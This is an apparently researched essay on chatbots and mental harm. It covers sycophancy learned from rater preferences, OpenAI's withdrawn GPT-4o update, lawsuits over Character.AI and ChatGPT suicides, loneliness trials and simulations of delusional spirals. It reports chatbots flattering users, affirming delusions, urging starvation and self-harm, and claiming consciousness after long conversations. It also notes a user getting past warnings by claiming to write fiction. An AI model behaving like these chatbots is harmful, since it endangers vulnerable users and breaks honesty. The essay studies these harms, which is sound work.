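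Raters like accurate answers, but they also like hearing that they are right. Suppose Marta gets two equally well-written replies about her plan to wear yellow for a year. One calls the plan inspired and the other mentions her office dress code. If raters prefer the flattering reply 55 times out of 100, the reward model will learn to score flattery slightly higher. Training pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring replies, so it may end up flattering Marta far more than 55% of the time. Engineers can counter this by limiting how far the chatbot drifts from its earlier behaviour, or by adding other scores that reward accuracy. How much the finished product flatters users depends on how engineers balance these measures.

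On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. In an account published the following week, the company wrote that the chatbot had been flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and "urging impulsive actions". The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

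OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its manner was slightly off.

This is strong evidence for one part of the critics' argument. OpenAI changed how it used customers' approval, which made a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users more likely to urge rash acts, and customers' approval then helped to hide the mistake. The episode is weaker evidence that companies put engagement above everything else, because OpenAI withdrew a version that users had liked, although public ridicule gave it another reason to do so. The update also can't have started the wave of "awakened" personas, which had begun several weeks earlier.

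### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI's maker and its two founders is the fullest statement of the charge against the industry. The state filed it in January with many details blacked out. It alleges that the founders made the chatbots seem human to win users' trust, gave them poor filters and, until late 2025, took users' word for their age. The company wrote on its own help page that "Characters are good at pretending to be real".

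Kentucky also argues that the founders knew about the dangers. Both had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release, partly because of safety concerns. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later described the plan for Character.AI as to "launch as fast as we can". The state presents this as recklessness, though most founders of technology companies have probably said something similar. More seriously, the complaint cites a *60 Minutes* report that Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13, had mentioned her intention to the app's chatbots 55 times, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help for her.

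On 7 October 2026 the state filed an unredacted version, with examples of chats that it dates to 2025. According to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), one chatbot insulted a user who felt down about their appearance and recommended starvation. Another told someone considering self-harm that going further could help them "feel more alive". In an email to the company's help centre, a user reported that a chatbot had mocked them as mentally ill and told them to kill themselves. If the quotations are accurate, the chatbots proposed and urged harmful acts as well as agreeing with users.

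But the insults don't fit the argument about engagement very well, since calling a user "ugly as hell" seems a poor way to keep a customer. A chatbot might produce such a reply because someone has given it a cruel persona, and a good filter would block it. The insults are therefore better evidence for Kentucky's claim that the company released the product without adequate safeguards than for its claim that the company designed it to create attachment. The reply about self-harm fits the engagement argument better, because it made something the user already had in mind sound appealing.

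Horwitz points out that it is not clear how any of these chats came about. The earlier messages might show a distressed child, an adult writing a dark story or somebody testing the filters. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's request for comment, but it has said it prioritises users' safety. It announced that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s from 24 November 2025, and has introduced tools for users in crisis. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes new content filters and age verification, and quotes a user who found a newer model generic. The company seems to have accepted a less appealing product, at least in this case, although rising costs may explain the change of model.

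Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour on the current app and could not. This is mildly reassuring about the current product but poor evidence about 2025, because the safeguards have since changed and a single tester could easily miss a rare failure. Kentucky maintains that children can still get in with a false birth date. It also cites researchers for *60 Minutes* who did this after the company had announced its changes, then clicked past a suicide-help message and kept chatting.

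### From a long conversation to an act

The argument's last step is its weakest, because keeping someone talking is not the same as moving them to act. In the experiment with Jessie, the researchers measured seconds, messages and words. Being curious enough to stay and hear one more thing is far from being ready to stop a prescribed medicine because Jessie approved. Many people spend whole evenings on video games without doing anything unusual afterwards.

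A company does not profit from its users' harmful acts. A user who dies or goes into hospital stops paying, and Character.AI lists its legal costs among the causes of its bankruptcy. If design does lead people into harm, the harm is a by-product of features the company wanted for other reasons.

Sycophancy is a more direct way for design to influence what users do, since a chatbot's approval might persuade a wavering user to act. Experiments can test whether it does. But this influence doesn't depend on long conversations, because a chatbot could approve a dangerous plan within five minutes, even if its maker didn't care how long the user stayed.

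People who hold this view can reply that time still matters indirectly. The more someone talks to a chatbot, the more chances it has to say something dangerous, and a strongly attached user may spend less time with friends or relatives who would have objected. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that a chatbot encouraged Sewell Setzer to engage exclusively with it. An indirect effect is plausible but hard to test by comparing heavy users with everyone else. Replika's heaviest users tended to be ill, divorced or out of work, so they would probably come to harm more often than other people even if the app had no effect on them.

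## The view that chatbots reflect existing trouble and often relieve it

Sceptics of the case against chatbots think users' existing troubles explain most of the tragedies. They believe people such as Replika's heaviest users turn to chatbots because they are already lonely, ill or suicidal, and that some would come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote. Many also believe chatbots comfort far more people than they hurt.

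### Troubled people seek out chatbots

Sceptics argue that a suicide after chatbot use does not show that the chatbot contributed, because the user may already have been in danger. People who ring a crisis line are more likely than others to die by suicide for the same reason, and this is not evidence that crisis lines cause suicide. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would die by suicide in any given week even if the chatbot had no influence on anyone.

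Chatbots also leave an unusually full record of their conversations. A suicidal teenager may spend as many hours listening to music or lying awake as he does talking to a chatbot, but relatives who search his phone afterwards will find the chatbot's messages. Those messages may seem more important than they were because few other records remain.

There is good evidence that companion apps attract lonely people. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard questionnaire, 90% counted as lonely, compared with 53% in earlier research on American students. The two figures come from different surveys, so the gap is approximate. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that 19.5% of Replika's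 user reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's.

Neither finding shows whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, of the University of British Columbia (UBC), surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more, as the sceptics would expect. But people who used chatbots more also went on to feel more isolated. Both effects were small and about the same size, and Folk warned that other changes in people's lives might explain them. On this evidence, lonelier people do turn to chatbots more, but that probably doesn't fully explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use.

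Selection also explains patterns across groups better than it explains individual cases. Thongbue Wongbandue's cognitive impairments may explain why he believed "Big sis Billie", but the invitation came from the chatbot. Earlier illness doesn't rule out a contribution from the chatbot. If a frail person broke a hip on an icy path where a younger person would only be bruised, we would still blame the ice. If suicidal people are easier to influence, a chatbot's encouragement can do them more harm.

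### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

OpenAI set out the most detailed version of the selection argument in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents. It argued, based on his full chat history, that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Raine had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his repeated requests for help. OpenAI also says that he looked for information about suicide elsewhere, including on at least one other AI service.

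If accurate, these statements are evidence against any claim that ChatGPT made a healthy boy suicidal, but they are much weaker evidence against the allegation that it helped a suicidal boy carry out a plan and hide it. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them may still be influenced towards or away from acting on them.

The company's other main point is that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help at least 100 times, or roughly once every two days on average. It would be unfair to say that the chatbot simply urged him on. But the system also seems to have detected danger repeatedly, and the conversations continued. A referral that a user has seen fifty times may have little effect on him, particularly if the chatbot then goes back to discussing his plan.

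OpenAI also argues that Raine misused the product, because its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and that he got past some warnings by claiming he was inventing a character. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used it "in the very way it was programmed to act". A breach of the terms may matter to a court deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't help show how the messages affected him. The claim about the invented character is more relevant, because a chatbot has less reason to intervene when a user is writing fiction. Even so, a listener who had already heard about his years of suicidal thoughts should have doubted that the questions were for a story.

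OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents' lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and later wrote that the family had chosen to keep only some of them secret. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to OpenAI's own summary, which also picks out the messages that help its side.

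### Delusions about earlier machines

People with psychosis built delusions around new technology long before chatbots existed. In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem Hospital, described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was controlling his mind with an "air loom", a machine that used gases and magnetism. In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk published a paper on the "influencing machine" that some patients with schizophrenia believed their enemies were using to put thoughts and pictures into their heads. These patients explained its workings with the technology they knew, such as levers, wires and batteries. Later patients have blamed radio, television, satellites and the internet.

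Sceptics conclude that the illness produces the delusion and the technology only supplies the details. Someone who would have complained of radio waves in 1930 may now talk about a sentient AI. Stein-Erik Soelberg's fear that his mother was poisoning him is also a kind of delusion that people had about their relatives long before computers existed.

The history does show that a strange belief about a chatbot is poor evidence that the chatbot caused it. But Matthews's air loom did not exist, and a radio station broadcasts the same programme to everyone, so neither could reply to a deluded person or tell him that he was right. Tausk's patients also feared their machines, whereas many people in the recent cases trusted the chatbot and asked it for advice. The earlier cases therefore cannot settle whether a chatbot that agrees with a deluded person makes him worse.

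### The students who said Replika kept them alive

Thirty of the students in the Replika survey, or 3%, wrote without being asked that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that Replika had almost certainly, at least once, been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". Elsewhere in the paper, Maples and colleagues say that Replika halted the same thirty students' suicidal thoughts, which is a weaker claim than preventing an attempt.

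Many more students reported milder benefits. About half used Replika as a friend who was always available and did not judge them, and 23.6% described changes in how they behaved or thought, such as coping better with stress in a relationship. At least one benefit was reported by 63.3% of students. Outside the group of thirty, 23% said the app had stimulated their relationships with other people and 8% said it had displaced them, while the rest did not say. Complaints were rare, though one student felt dependent on the app for their mental health.

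These accounts should be judged by the same standard as the accounts of harm. A student who says Replika saved her life is making a claim about what would have happened without it, as the Belgian man's widow did. Both women may be right, but they have no way to check. It would be inconsistent to believe the thirty students and dismiss Michael Lines, who says ChatGPT urged him on, or to do the reverse.

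The sample also favours positive accounts. It excludes students who disliked Replika and left within a month, as well as any who had died. The researchers warn about selection bias. They collected the answers in late 2021, when Replika combined its language model with a library of replies developed from clinical psychologists' scripts. It also referred users to crisis lines if they typed certain words. A character that a teenager has written on another app may lack comparable safeguards.

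Still, if even one of the thirty was right, the app saved about one life per thousand long-term student users, which would be impressive for any free app. The evidence is better for Jaswant Singh Chail's surrender at Windsor, which the judge attributed to the words of his chatbot, Sarai.

Other testimony is less dramatic and probably more typical. Of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness, 89.2% were positive, compared with 64.1% of the rest. A user of another companion app, iGirl, wrote, "I just started and I already feel less lonely." *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study of 19 people who used generative chatbots for their mental health. They spoke of an emotional sanctuary but also wanted stronger safeguards.

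### Relief for an hour and relief for a fortnight

De Freitas and colleagues became interested in loneliness after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that the app reduced it. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities, including talking to a chatbot, and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot was an early version of Jessie, the companion that some of the same researchers later used to study goodbyes.

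| Activity for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with Jessie | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie in the belief that it was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |

Jessie did about as well as a human stranger, while the change after YouTube was too small to rule out chance. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to Jessie as an AI. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly because of a confusing question, but the results held when they included them.

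In a second, week-long experiment, people who talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day felt about six points less lonely after each session than before it. But loneliness also declined over the week in a comparison group that only filled in a daily questionnaire, so the experiment is stronger evidence of repeated short-term relief than of lasting improvement.

The researchers then compared a caring companion with a formal, unemotional assistant built on the same model. The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1, largely because people felt the companion had heard them. Warmth therefore seems to provide most of the comfort, which complicates the case of critics who blame it for drawing people in. A company that made its chatbot colder might lose much of the benefit along with whatever risk it removed.

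Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted another student and by around 2% in each of the other two groups. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood compared with journaling, but did not make them less lonely.

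The comparison may slightly favour the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Neither point explains why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) likewise found that three weeks of daily chatbot use had no significant effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. The chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which may be a modest benefit in itself.

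UBC's researchers suggest that more isolated people, such as the elderly, might benefit more than students surrounded by company, but there is little evidence on this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants and found no significant reduction in loneliness, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

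The short and long studies are largely consistent. Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a few hours, but there is little evidence so far that people are less lonely a few weeks later. Brief relief may still matter a great deal to someone in a crisis.

### Therapy chatbots are a different product

The most impressive results come from software that clinicians designed as treatment. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a generative chatbot they had been developing with psychologists and psychiatrists since 2019. They gave it to 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder and compared them with 104 people without access to it. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with generalised anxiety. Concerns about weight and body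 image fell by 19% among those at risk of eating disorders.

These percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have come with time. The researchers also read the conversations so they could step in if a participant was in danger or the software replied badly, though they rarely had to. Companion apps generally work without such oversight, but the study's first author, Michael Heinz, said that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

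Other trials provide even less evidence about companions. In *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a modest improvement in depression but none in anxiety. Eight of the ten used chatbots that choose from prepared replies and so cannot compose a new reply endorsing someone's plan to stop taking medication.

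One small trial supports a broader benefit. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), Kuta, Novak and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced scores on one depression questionnaire by a similar amount compared with no treatment. Neither significantly improved scores on a second depression questionnaire or on measures of anxiety and well-being. If larger trials replicate the reduction on the first questionnaire, sceptics could fairly argue that an ordinary chatbot sometimes does part of a therapist's job.

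However, products seem to differ greatly in how they respond to a crisis. One evaluation cited in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately. Therabot's results therefore support building more chatbots like it, but they are only a weak reason to trust Replika or a character on Chai.

### When a companion changes or disappears

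Some of the strongest testimony for this view comes from people who have lost a companion chatbot. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users felt that a partner had turned cold overnight. Moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. The company later restored the feature for existing customers. When Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, young users filled forums with grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens", according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). The protests over GPT-4o were similar.

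Sceptics see this grief as a sign of how much comfort the chatbots gave, and critics see it as a sign of dependence. A person can be both comforted by a chatbot and dependent on it. The distress does not show whether someone was better off with the chatbot, since people are miserable when they lose a good friend and also when they give up cigarettes. Knowing how users felt some months later would be more informative.

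In the closest thing to such a test, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. But 84.4% used AI mainly for productivity, and choosing to go two weeks without it is very different from losing a partner permanently. A company that withdraws a companion chatbot should still expect some of the people who rely on it to be in danger, even if withdrawing it is the right decision.

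### What an average can hide

A chatbot can help most of its users and seriously harm a few without the harm being apparent in the average result. In the week-long experiment with Jessie, 314 people completed every session, and loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points per session. If one of them had instead become 60 points lonelier each time, the average improvement would still have been 5.7 points.

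Very rare harms would probably not appear in such a study. If a chatbot led one user in 10,000 to serious self-harm, a trial with 300 users would have about a 97% chance of including no such case. The same rate would mean a thousand cases among ten million users.

The trials also left out many of the people critics worry about most. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, partly to avoid causing distress. The UBC trial recruited first-term students, and the Dartmouth trial recruited people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders and had clinicians on hand. None of these trials was designed to study people with psychosis, and all were shorter than the seven months Adam Raine spent talking to ChatGPT.

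## The view that user and chatbot amplify each other

Many psychiatric researchers think critics and sceptics each have part of the explanation. In their view, a user brings a suspicion or a hope, the chatbot agrees and adds to it, and each pushes the other further than either would have gone alone. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this bidirectional belief amplification in *Technological folie à deux*. *Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

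In March 2026 *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a review of 20 cases reported in the media, led by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises the review as describing people who begin with ordinary use, drift away from what others around them believe, and eventually act on their new beliefs. These beliefs often concern a spiritual awakening, a sentient AI or a romance with the chatbot. According to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, the review concluded that chatbots might confirm or strengthen delusions and grandiose ideas, above all in people already prone to psychosis.

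### One turn of the loop

Suppose Marta's colleagues go to lunch without her. She asks a chatbot whether they are excluding her, and adds that she may be overthinking it. A friend might ask whether her colleagues knew she was in the office. A sycophantic chatbot is more likely to reply that her feelings are valid and that it does sound as if they left her out on purpose.

The chatbot may also add details, for example by suggesting that Marta's colleagues resent her for a recent promotion. This gives her an explanation for their behaviour that she had not thought of and something new to watch for. Press reports describe the same pattern in Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations. As Augustin and colleagues recount, his mother reacted angrily when he switched off a printer they shared. ChatGPT reportedly treated her anger as further evidence against her, suggesting that it fitted someone "protecting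 a surveillance asset".

The next day, two colleagues stop talking when Marta walks in. People tend to notice and remember whatever fits their suspicions (confirmation bias), so she makes more of this than she would have a week earlier. She then asks the chatbot why her colleagues are excluding her. She now assumes that they are, and if the chatbot simply answers the question, its reply will rest on the same assumption.

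By this point the conversation is also influencing the chatbot. Its earlier replies are part of the text it predicts from, so it tends to continue in a similar way. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it happens without retraining the model. If the conversation already contains twenty replies agreeing that Marta's colleagues are against her, another is likely to follow. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied real chat logs and found that this consistency with earlier replies was an especially strong influence.

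The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the beginning of a long conversation. Some models can now take in more than a million tokens. If they also have persistent memory, a feedback loop between user and chatbot that would once have broken within an evening can continue for months.

Augustin and colleagues warn against taking the comparison with *folie à deux* too literally, because a chatbot has no delusion of its own to pass on. They think the comparison does capture the fact that nobody in the conversation objects.

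### How four agreements turn 10% into 90%

A user can be misled in this way without reasoning badly. Suppose Marta first thinks there is a 10% chance that her colleagues are excluding her, and believes the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, she should triple the odds each time it agrees that they are excluding her.

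| Times the chatbot has agreed | Odds that Marta is right | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

Her arithmetic is correct, but she misjudges the chatbot. If it always agrees, it would have agreed whether or not her colleagues were excluding her, so its agreement is not evidence either way. However many times it agrees, she should still think the chance is 10%.

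She also treats the four agreements as independent, as if she had asked four people. Even if the chatbot did agree more readily with true ideas, its later replies may mostly repeat its first one, so four agreements may be little better evidence than one.

A single objection from the chatbot could undo much of the damage. Suppose Marta thinks it agrees with 90% of true ideas and 30% of false ones, which keeps the ratio at three to one. It would then object to 10% of true ideas and 70% of false ones, so an objection should divide her odds by seven. If the chatbot objected after agreeing four times, her belief would fall from 90% to 56%.

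### Simulations of a flattering chatbot

Marta's example contains only half of the loop, because the chatbot agrees with her no matter how sure she is. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled both halves mathematically. They wanted to know whether a perfectly rational user could fall into a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms or extends them.

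In one simulation, a user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, picking at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if it has to. She then updates her belief by Bayes's rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

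The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. To become that sure, she needed to receive twelve more messages for the false claim than for the true one. With an impartial chatbot, she hardly ever became that sure of the false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, she did in half of the conversations, because she became convinced of whichever opinion she had voiced first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten misled her significantly more often than an impartial one.

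Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled the user less often than the sycophantic chatbot did, so sycophancy added to the harm done by false information.

Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Although only 40% of the evidence supports the false claim, a chatbot with two pieces to choose from has at least one supporting piece 64% of the time.

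Knowing that the chatbot may be sycophantic only partly protects the user. In further simulations, the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering her and estimated from its replies how often it did so. She spiralled much less often as a result. If the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she soon noticed and discounted its replies. But when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, she still became convinced of the false claim significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, because the honest replies gave her some reason to trust it. Flattery that used only true facts was even harder for her to detect.

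Real users may do worse. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men carried on even after they began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

The model makes spirals easier in one important respect, because the simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, whereas Marta could ask a colleague about the lunch. The simulated user also starts at 50%, which is high for an outlandish idea. The researchers report that a more sceptical starting point reduces the number of spirals but leaves the pattern unchanged. Their results are good evidence that sycophancy is enough to produce a spiral in principle, but they cannot show how often this happens to real people.

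Dohnány and colleagues simulated the loop with conversations in ordinary language. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia whose team had not invited them to lunch. Another copy played the chatbot, using one of six conversational styles that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, more paranoia in one party's message predicted more in the other's next message. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user, where zero would mean no relationship.

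This is reasonable evidence that a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user, but weak evidence of the reverse, because a language model played the user and language models readily go along with whatever is in the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

If user and chatbot amplify each other, changing the behaviour of one should slow the escalation in both. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested this with simulated users and three language models, including GPT-5. The users' delusional language grew much less when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies based on how much of it the user was currently producing.

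### What a long conversation does to the chatbot

Companies have known for years that chatbots can become unreliable in long conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 for this reason. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations. In its tests of responses to users at risk of suicide or self-harm over 40 turns, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 got worse as messages accumulated, while the October version remained more stable.

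The text in a long conversation can shift a model's answers even when nobody is trying to persuade it. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after it was given 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of two weeks of everyday conversations with a chatbot, in which personalisation often made the chatbot more agreeable or more likely to mirror the user's views.

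*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with delusional material. In a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee to log evidence for the simulation.

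The researchers then had five models respond to new messages from Lee, first with none of this conversation as context, then with the first 50 turns and then with all 116. The turns were presented as though the model being tested had written the chatbot's side. Some messages invited the model to declare its love, for example, or to approve of Lee cutting off his family. People with psychology training, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting help.

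| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Already risky without it (1.65), with no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
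| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, then levelled off |

GPT-4o shows the loop most clearly. When asked about consciousness with no earlier conversation, it said it was not conscious. After all 116 turns, it described itself as "an emergent mind". Claude and GPT-5.2 instead treated the same history as evidence that Lee was unwell. Both sometimes apologised for having gone along with him earlier, which the researchers think may help a user accept the change without feeling betrayed.

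Gemini often accepted the delusion and argued only against acting on it. After 50 turns, it urged Lee to keep taking his medication, telling him this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. Nicholls and colleagues think this protection is fragile, because a user who still believes the delusion may decide for himself what to do about it. Soelberg's messages raise the same concern.

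Open flattery was uncommon in all five models, and some of the most harmful replies contained none. The riskier models more often reasoned from Lee's beliefs as though they were facts, so a company that trained its chatbot only to stop praising users might not prevent the user and chatbot from amplifying each other.

The study is limited because it used one invented conversation, which another model had helped to write, and mostly one reply to each message at each length. The researchers tested the models in December 2025 through a developers' interface, and companies' apps can behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compares the two, points out that researchers hardly ever test the apps people use.

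Longer conversation histories made delusion-linked behaviour substantially more common in DelusionEval, a test that Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built from real transcripts of people who reported psychological harm. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers added another 350 earlier messages. Every family of models tested, including Claude and GPT, showed substantial rates of such behaviour. Given these results, it is too early to conclude that a long history makes the better models safer. Real conversations are messier than Lee's, and their warning signs may be harder to recognise.

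### Who should be most at risk

Marta's example suggests that a user is likely to be more vulnerable if they already find the false idea fairly plausible, give the chatbot's agreement too much weight, or hear from nobody else.

People with psychosis are at risk partly because they tend to reach confident conclusions on little evidence. If Marta treated each agreement as multiplying her odds by nine instead of three, her confidence would rise from 10% to 90% after two agreements instead of four. Dohnány and colleagues also expect greater risk among people who are socially anxious or insecure in their relationships, since they may prefer a companion that cannot reject them. Lonely people, who tend to use chatbots more, also have fewer friends to contradict what the chatbot tells them.

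Augustin and colleagues list lack of sleep, drug use and a family history of psychosis as further risks. Some of these risks can reinforce themselves. A chatbot is available all night, so a user can lose sleep talking to it, which may make the next conversation more dangerous.

Under this theory, people with no history of mental illness can also be harmed, but in a different way. Augustin and colleagues compare these users to people who gradually adopt a conspiracy theory or join a cult. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that only agrees may be most dangerous to people who already have delusional ideas, while one that invents new material could draw in people who would never have thought of it themselves. Nobody has yet tested this on real users.

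It is less clear that seeing a chatbot as a friend makes someone easier to persuade. Dohnány and colleagues cite a general-knowledge experiment in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious predicted the shift less well. If that holds for delusions, a user who treats ChatGPT as an impartial expert could be as vulnerable as one in love with a companion chatbot.

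### What would count against the theory

Conversations clearly change what many chatbots write, but there is less evidence so far that the replies then make users more certain of their beliefs. To show this, researchers need to study people. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose asking users after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider counter-evidence and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. If people became no more certain after talking to an agreeable chatbot than after talking to a neutral one, user and chatbot could not be amplifying each other in this way, and the sceptics' explanation would be much more plausible.

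The theory would also be hard to defend if a chatbot's replies were equally harmful whatever the user had written before, because that would be a simpler kind of product failure. Grok came close to this in the test with Lee, where it accepted and extended delusions as early as its reply to a first message.

A link between long conversations and delusions would not show that user and chatbot amplify each other, because people who are becoming manic often talk more and sleep less whether or not they use a chatbot. A better test would let people talk for as long as they liked but regularly clear the chatbot's memory for a randomly chosen half of them. The theory predicts that false beliefs would grow more slowly in that half. If they grew just as fast, the accumulated conversation would matter much less than these researchers think.

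## Who introduces the harmful idea: evidence from chat logs

Chat logs record who wrote what and in what order, so they should show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a harmful idea. In the logs studied so far, chatbots clearly endorsed users' false beliefs and added to them. It is much less clear from these logs who first thought of acting on those beliefs.

### How researchers obtain logs

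Companies such as OpenAI hold the most complete logs and sometimes publish statistics based on them, but outside researchers usually have to ask users for copies. SPIRALS, a research project at Stanford University, invites people who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot to describe it and, if they wish, send their transcripts. Support groups help find people willing to share transcripts. One of these groups, the Human Line Project, has received 350 cases, according to Futurism.

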